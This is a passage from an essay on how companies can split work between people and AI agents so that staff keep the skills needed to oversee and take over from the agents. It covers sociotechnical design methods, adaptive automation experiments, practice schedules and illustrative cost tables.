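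Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how long any of this took. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, which could reflect the weaknesses of agents in mid-2025 more than any lasting advantage of frequent checks. Their habits may not suit newer agents that work reliably for longer.

### Whether people like the job that remains

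Fragmented work may also be less satisfying. In 1976 the organizational psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that people are more motivated when their job lets them complete a whole, identifiable piece of work, a quality they called task identity. They proposed that varied skills, importance to others, autonomy and feedback also motivate people. In 2007 Stephen Humphrey and his colleagues reviewed 259 studies and found that people who reported more task identity tended to be more satisfied, though the link was weaker than for autonomy. Much of this evidence comes from people rating their own jobs, and satisfied people may describe their jobs more favorably.

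An engineer who used to handle a repair from the first complaint to the release now starts partway through, hands it to the agent and later takes it back. According to Hackman and Oldham's theory, she should enjoy this less. If the agent does everything up to the release decision, she may feel even less ownership of the repair. But she may not miss writing tests, and workers in the surveys described earlier were keen to hand over tasks that felt pointless. Her satisfaction will depend partly on whether reading the agent's records feels less pointless than the steps it replaced.

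Agents can also let people do a larger part of the work than before. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had known for less than a month. Without an agent, someone else might have had to write that feature. The developer therefore had a more complete piece of work, but admitted to not knowing Go well enough to judge the code, and had reviewed every line and found that they "looked legit".

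## Can planned practice or a different split solve the problem?

The best argument for complementary allocation is that a company can change what its agents do at any time, but can't quickly replace a skill that its staff have lost or never learned. An engineer can hand another step to an agent in an afternoon, while learning to find the causes of faults may take her years. The company should therefore decide first what people must be able to do, and then choose which steps to automate so that they can learn and keep those skills.

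For the billing program, a team might decide that at least two engineers must be able to recognize when an agent has named the wrong cause and, if necessary, make the repair by hand. It would then look for ordinary work that maintains these skills. If reading the agent's log is enough, the agent can keep all three of its steps in the original split. If engineers have to reproduce faults to stay good at finding causes, they might do so in one repair out of five. That would add an average of 6 minutes per repair, a small part of the time the agent saves.

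Without such a decision, people may gradually delegate more than they would have chosen in advance. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this, in which a person's skill and reliance on AI affect each other. If the amount of delegation is fixed, skill settles at the same level regardless of where it started. If people adjust how much they delegate based on recent results, some may keep learning while others end up delegating persistently and losing their skill. As the AI improves, more starting points lead to persistent delegation and skill loss, even though the AI's help appears beneficial for longer.

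The model is deliberately simple and does not estimate how many workers would end up in either group. A fixed rule also does not guarantee that workers stay skilled, because a company could fix delegation at a level that leaves everyone unskilled. But the model gives a reason to choose the level with skill in mind, rather than let each week's results determine it.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people have good reason to delegate first whatever frees up the most judgment for other decisions, so they may always hand over the same task and lose the same narrow skill. It offers no sure remedy, but suggests that people reflect on how their own abilities may be declining. But people are poor judges of their own decline. A rule that an engineer must reproduce every fifth fault herself works even if she hasn't noticed any.

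### KOMPASS

KOMPASS is a method of complementary allocation that work psychologists at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich developed for automated factories. It belongs to the sociotechnical design tradition, which grew out of studies of British coal mines where productivity had fallen after new machinery arrived. The mines had replaced small, self-organized groups of multiskilled miners with larger shifts of specialists. When something went wrong, the specialists lacked the competence and motivation to coordinate directly with each other.

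Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002), in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, reject the leftover principle, the comparison principle and allocation by cost because none of them is meant to create a meaningful job. Under the leftover principle and allocation by cost, a person's job is a by-product of the technical design. With KOMPASS, the team designs the job deliberately, using criteria at three levels. The questions below about the billing repair are illustrations.

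| Level | Some of the criteria | A question about the billing repair |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | Transparent process, decision authority, flexibility | Can the engineer follow what the agent did and take a step back from it? |
| The person's task | Completeness, planning and decisions, opportunities to learn | Does she still plan repairs and find out whether her plans worked? |
| The whole work system | Independence, members with several skills, autonomy of the group | Can the team repair the program if the agent or one engineer is unavailable? |

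A design team first organizes the project. Experts then analyse how people do the work now, the team examines its own assumptions about designing the new system, and finally the team turns the criteria into requirements. The people whose work will change also take part in the process. The requirements apply to the technology as well as the jobs, so a team could reject an agent that keeps no readable record of its actions.

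Dynamic coupling, one of the criteria at the first level, applies particularly well to AI agents. It means that a worker should be able to choose when, where and how to do a step, and how much attention to give it. An agent does badly on this criterion if it interrupts the engineer whenever it needs approval, and better if it leaves finished work in a queue.

Černetič and Blatnik (2005), in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, applied KOMPASS to work that is closer to an office job. A Slovenian maker of electricity meters used a computer system to order about 360 components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones, with around 90 delivery requests a day. The evaluators scored each criterion by multiplying a weight from 0 to 2 by a mark from 1 to 5. The system did best on individual tasks. It had the most room for improvement in how it divided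 functions between people and machines, where Černetič and Blatnik recommended more flexibility.

The final marks came from an extended interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software. People who ordered parts with it all day might have marked it differently. Černetič and Blatnik also did not redesign the system and measure what changed. They showed that a team can use KOMPASS outside a production line, but not that the resulting split of tasks keeps people skilled.

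Their evaluation also took more than a year, and a company might replace its agent several times in that period. But what engineers must be able to do changes more slowly than what agents can do, so the company could keep its requirements for the engineers' role and check only whether each new split still meets them.

### Newer methods for AI

Toni Waefler, who worked on KOMPASS, has also helped develop two methods for dividing work between people and AI. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) present the first in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*. A team studies how people actually do the work, lists what an AI could do, and describes the job this would leave for people. It then rates that job and revises the split until the job is acceptable. The team designs the screens only after that, because a good screen can't fix a role that nobody could perform.

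Two of the ratings address Bainbridge's concerns directly. A step rates high on "knowledge" if the person uses the relevant knowledge continuously, medium if occasionally and low if rarely. It rates high on "learning" if the person gains experience, reflects on it and can try out the resulting ideas. In the original billing split, finding the cause would rate high on knowledge, and writing the change would rate low. Whether that low rating matters depends on whether engineers need to write code to find causes, which the ratings don't measure.

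Zinsli and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. An AI could analyse data from past projects and produce the requirements for each new system, but the engineers would lose the understanding they need to check those requirements and plan the system. In the final design, engineers analyse the data without AI, propose possible systems and say how well they expect each to work. The AI lists evidence for and against each proposal.

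Such a design also has a drawback. In this example, the company wanted AI partly because its staff had too much old project data to use, but the final design leaves them to read that data unaided. As a compromise, the AI could find the ten most similar projects for the engineers to analyze.

The second method gives people many small agents to direct instead of one large one. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, call these small agents primitives. Each has a clear purpose and works in steps that a person can follow. In railway control, a primitive could list the trains affected by a disruption at a certain place and time. Choosing the best way to reroute those trains is too large a task for one primitive, because it combines several actions and trade-offs. A person sets the strategy and decides which primitives to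 use.

With this design, work returns to the person after each small piece, so it loses the main advantage of a long chain. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system. The AI4REALNET project, in which they developed the method, plans to test primitives in later stages.

Some evidence suggests that people take over more easily when they have had less automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people did a simulated air traffic control task with automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people with a lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those with a higher degree. This supports choosing a different split when a person must respond within seconds. It is weak evidence for cases where an engineer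 can take an extra ten minutes, or where skills fade over years.

### Practising on real work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. They would practise on the plant they might have to take over, see at once whether an adjustment worked, and refresh their picture of the plant's current state. She reported no trial of the idea and expected some readers to find it laughable. Operators' mistakes during that period would affect real production.

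The same practice is safer in software because an engineer can write a change in a separate copy of the program. In the earlier example where a company lost 158 hours a year to rustiness, writing every twentieth change by hand would take the engineer about 10 hours a year. This would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about 6% of the loss, but nobody has measured whether writing ten more changes by hand each year would be enough to do that.

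In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when conditions are suitable. US rules also require airline pilots to train in certain manoeuvres flown by hand, including flight with unreliable airspeed readings. But time at the controls alone would exercise the skill that the Boeing 747 pilots had kept best. Similarly, an engineer who types out a change that the agent has already planned would practise typing the change but not planning it.

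*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would build practice into the software that assigns work. To maintain people's skills, the software would occasionally give them tasks that it would otherwise give to agents, at a small loss of efficiency. Experts might also have to explain their judgments in detail or list in advance what could go wrong, so that they stay mentally engaged.

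The system would track each newcomer's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond their current ability. Agents would provide templates or share the work, then help less as the newcomer improved. The proposal recommends this over having newcomers watch agents.

It reports no trial of these ideas. The closest evidence is the school experiment with a tutor that gave hints, but the experiment did not match tasks to a student's progress. The system would also need a measure of each newcomer's skill, which is difficult to judge from work that an agent partly did. And a manager would have to resist cancelling the inefficient assignments in a busy month.

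### Returning a task for ten minutes

A system can also hand a task back to a person during a single working session, which engineers call adaptive automation. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, people's performance fell quickly when they only watched for failures, so designers introduced adaptive automation to give them small manual tasks from time to time.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed. One group took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In another group, whether participants got the task back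 depended on how well they had been monitoring the automation.

Both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation, which is encouraging because the manual period took up only 10 of the 90 minutes (11%). The second method could require even less manual work, since it spares people who are already paying attention. However, Bainbridge cites Ephrath and Young's observation that operators need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

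*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment and six others for a list of benefits that includes maintaining skills. The 1996 experiment can't support that benefit, because it measured whether people noticed failures, and 90 minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill through lack of use. The result is most relevant to someone who approves an agent's requests all afternoon. If they wrote a few customer emails themselves at three o'clock, they might read the agent's drafts more carefully at four. It is still unknown whether this works with agents.

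### Simulators and faults nobody has seen

Bainbridge recommended simulators where operators can't practise on the real process. A very crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one, which is more expensive. Pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognize some faults, provided the fault is visible once the readings have settled and the operator has time to wait for that. Faults that show only in how readings change over time require a simulator that displays those changes.

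Recognizing known faults doesn't prepare an operator for unknown ones, which may be why practice with puzzling instrument readings didn't seem to help the airline pilots. A simulator can only present faults that someone has thought of and programmed. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would respond to it. Bainbridge therefore wanted simulator training to teach general strategies. A trainer can use faults that are new to the trainee, who then practises working out a problem from the available information. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

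A software company has an advantage over a power plant here because it can run an exact copy of the billing program and put old faults back into it. But the copy doesn't include the outside services and conditions that affect the program. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that in an open, changing world no test before release can establish that its model of the outside world captures every condition that will matter. They mention a test that uses a stand-in for an outside service and ignores that service's limit on requests. Similarly, if customers are charged twice because the real payment service responds slowly, an engineer practising on a copy whose stand-in always responds quickly won't see that fault.

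Krentsel and colleagues propose using evidence from real use to revise requirements and tests. A company could revise its exercises the same way, turning each surprising failure into practice for the next month. These exercises would cover a new fault only after it had first occurred, so engineers would also need to practice investigating faults without any idea of the cause.

### Supports for people who oversee agents

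Mitchell and colleagues list measures that developers and employers could take to help people oversee agents. Some maintain skill and others protect attention.

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Exercises without AI | People regularly do the underlying work unaided |
| Rotation | People move between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of one task |
| Committing first | People record their own decision before they see the agent's |
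| Planted errors | The employer hides known errors in the agent's output and sees whether people catch them |
| Breaks and shifts | Nobody oversees agents for too long at a stretch |
| Separate roles | The person who checks the work gains nothing from approving it |

Only the first two give people regular practice at the whole task. Breaks may help an engineer read carefully, but they won't teach her how the billing code works. Committing to a diagnosis first could help a little with both. If she writes down what she thinks caused a fault before opening the agent's report, she practises diagnosis and finds out whether she was right. But she has to examine the fault herself, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

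Employers could plant errors to check whether people are losing the ability to review, and respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times reviews can leave the page open without reading it.

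Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research for many of these measures, and cite the 1996 flight simulation in support of rotation. None of the work described in this section, including theirs, tests these remedies on people who use AI agents, so the case for using them with agents rests on evidence from other kinds of automation and on argument.

### What an hour of practice each week costs

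Suppose one job in 200 contains a step that only a person can do. A worker who handles 20 jobs a week meets this step about once every ten weeks. Practising it for an hour every week would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Real cases would provide one of every ten practice hours, and her employer would have to stage the other nine. Handing ordinary jobs back to her wouldn't help much unless they use the same knowledge, because 199 out of 200 don't contain the step.

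Nine hours of exercises are worthwhile if they prevent enough failures. Suppose the company loses 60 hours of work to each botched case. The shares of botched cases below are invented too.

| Arrangement | Hours spent per real case, besides the case itself | Cases botched | Total cost per real case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No exercises | 0 | 40% | 24 hours |
| Practice every two weeks | 4 | 20% | 16 hours |
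| Practice every week | 9 | 10% | 15 hours |
| One specialist takes every case in a team of ten | 1 | 10% | 7 hours |

Weekly practice is much better than none, but hardly better than practice every two weeks. If practising every two weeks kept botched cases to 15%, it would use fewer hours overall than weekly practice. An employer therefore needs to know how fast this skill fades, and findings on skill decay vary too much to settle this. Weekly practice is also not worthwhile if a botched case wastes less than 30 hours, because the nine hours of exercises prevent only 0.3 botched cases.

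The arrangement in the last row needs no exercises. A team of ten handles 200 jobs a week, so the step comes up about once a week. If one person takes all the cases, she gets weekly practice on real work. The table includes an hour per case for her to get to know a job that a colleague started. The other nine workers will lose the skill, which is a problem when she is ill or leaves. With two specialists, each meets the step every two weeks, and the total rises to 13 hours if they botch 20% of cases. This is still less than the total with weekly exercises for everyone.

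This solution works only if colleagues can recognize the step when it comes up. If the hard part is noticing that an agent's ordinary-looking result is wrong, all ten workers need that skill, so the company can't leave it to a specialist. The table also omits the time needed to prepare exercises. A software company can keep preparation time short by reusing faults it has already repaired, but a law firm might have to write realistic disputes from scratch.

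### Competition

A company that spends 2.5% of its working time on practice has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. An agent may save far more time than this, but the rival saves that time too. The rival's staff may also seem just as capable for years if the agent rarely fails.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a similar problem, in which agents that compete on price or speed may skip expensive safety checks unless rules prevent it. It proposes compulsory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. A regulator could require practice in the same way, so that all competitors would bear the cost. Such a rule is easier to justify for airline pilots than for people who maintain billing software. Inspectors can also count hours of practice much more easily than they can measure skill, so a company could comply with useless exercises.

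Many companies would have reason to keep experienced engineers in practice even if no rule required it, because they bear the losses from their own botched cases. They have less reason to train newcomers, who may take their skills to a rival. Competition is therefore a stronger objection to plans for training newcomers than to keeping a few experienced engineers in practice.

### Exercises that feel pointless

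Staged work may bore people, and those who do it carelessly will learn little from it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage careful checking. Targets that discourage careful practice should be removed too, since an engineer whose bonus depends on the number of repairs she finishes will hurry through the exercise.

Hiding the exercises in real work would make people take them seriously, but Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in 200 jobs and the company plants nine more. A reviewer who catches all ten will think the agent fails in 5% of jobs when it fails in 0.5%, and may start redoing its work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway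 and checking the computer added to their workload.

The company can reduce this problem by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it planted, and by using real work more often and exercises less. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. They may have been bored, but evidently nobody had to make them practise. Some engineers might be equally glad to write a change by hand.

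### Steps that nobody should keep in practice for

For some steps, even regular practice leaves people too slow or too unreliable. Assigning such a step to a person gives the company someone to blame but does little to prevent harm. If the company in the example above could pause the job and send it to an outside expert for 10 hours' worth of fees, it would do better than with weekly exercises. Where a pause does little harm, an automatic stop may be all the company needs from its own staff or software.

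Where pausing is harmful, as when an agent blocks intruders on a network, Bainbridge's rule for very fast failures favors full automation. But that requires evidence about how the agent handles rare cases, which accumulates slowly. The team of ten sees the difficult step about 50 times a year. If an agent handled all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would be acceptable if a failure meant losing 60 hours, since the average loss would be at most about 3.5 hours per case, but not if a failure could bankrupt a customer.

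Bainbridge's other option was not to build the process. For an office, this usually means declining one kind of work or offering a slower version of it. A bank that can't find a person or an agent to stop fraudulent transfers within seconds could hold large transfers overnight. Customers would dislike the delay, but the bank's staff would have hours to examine each transfer.
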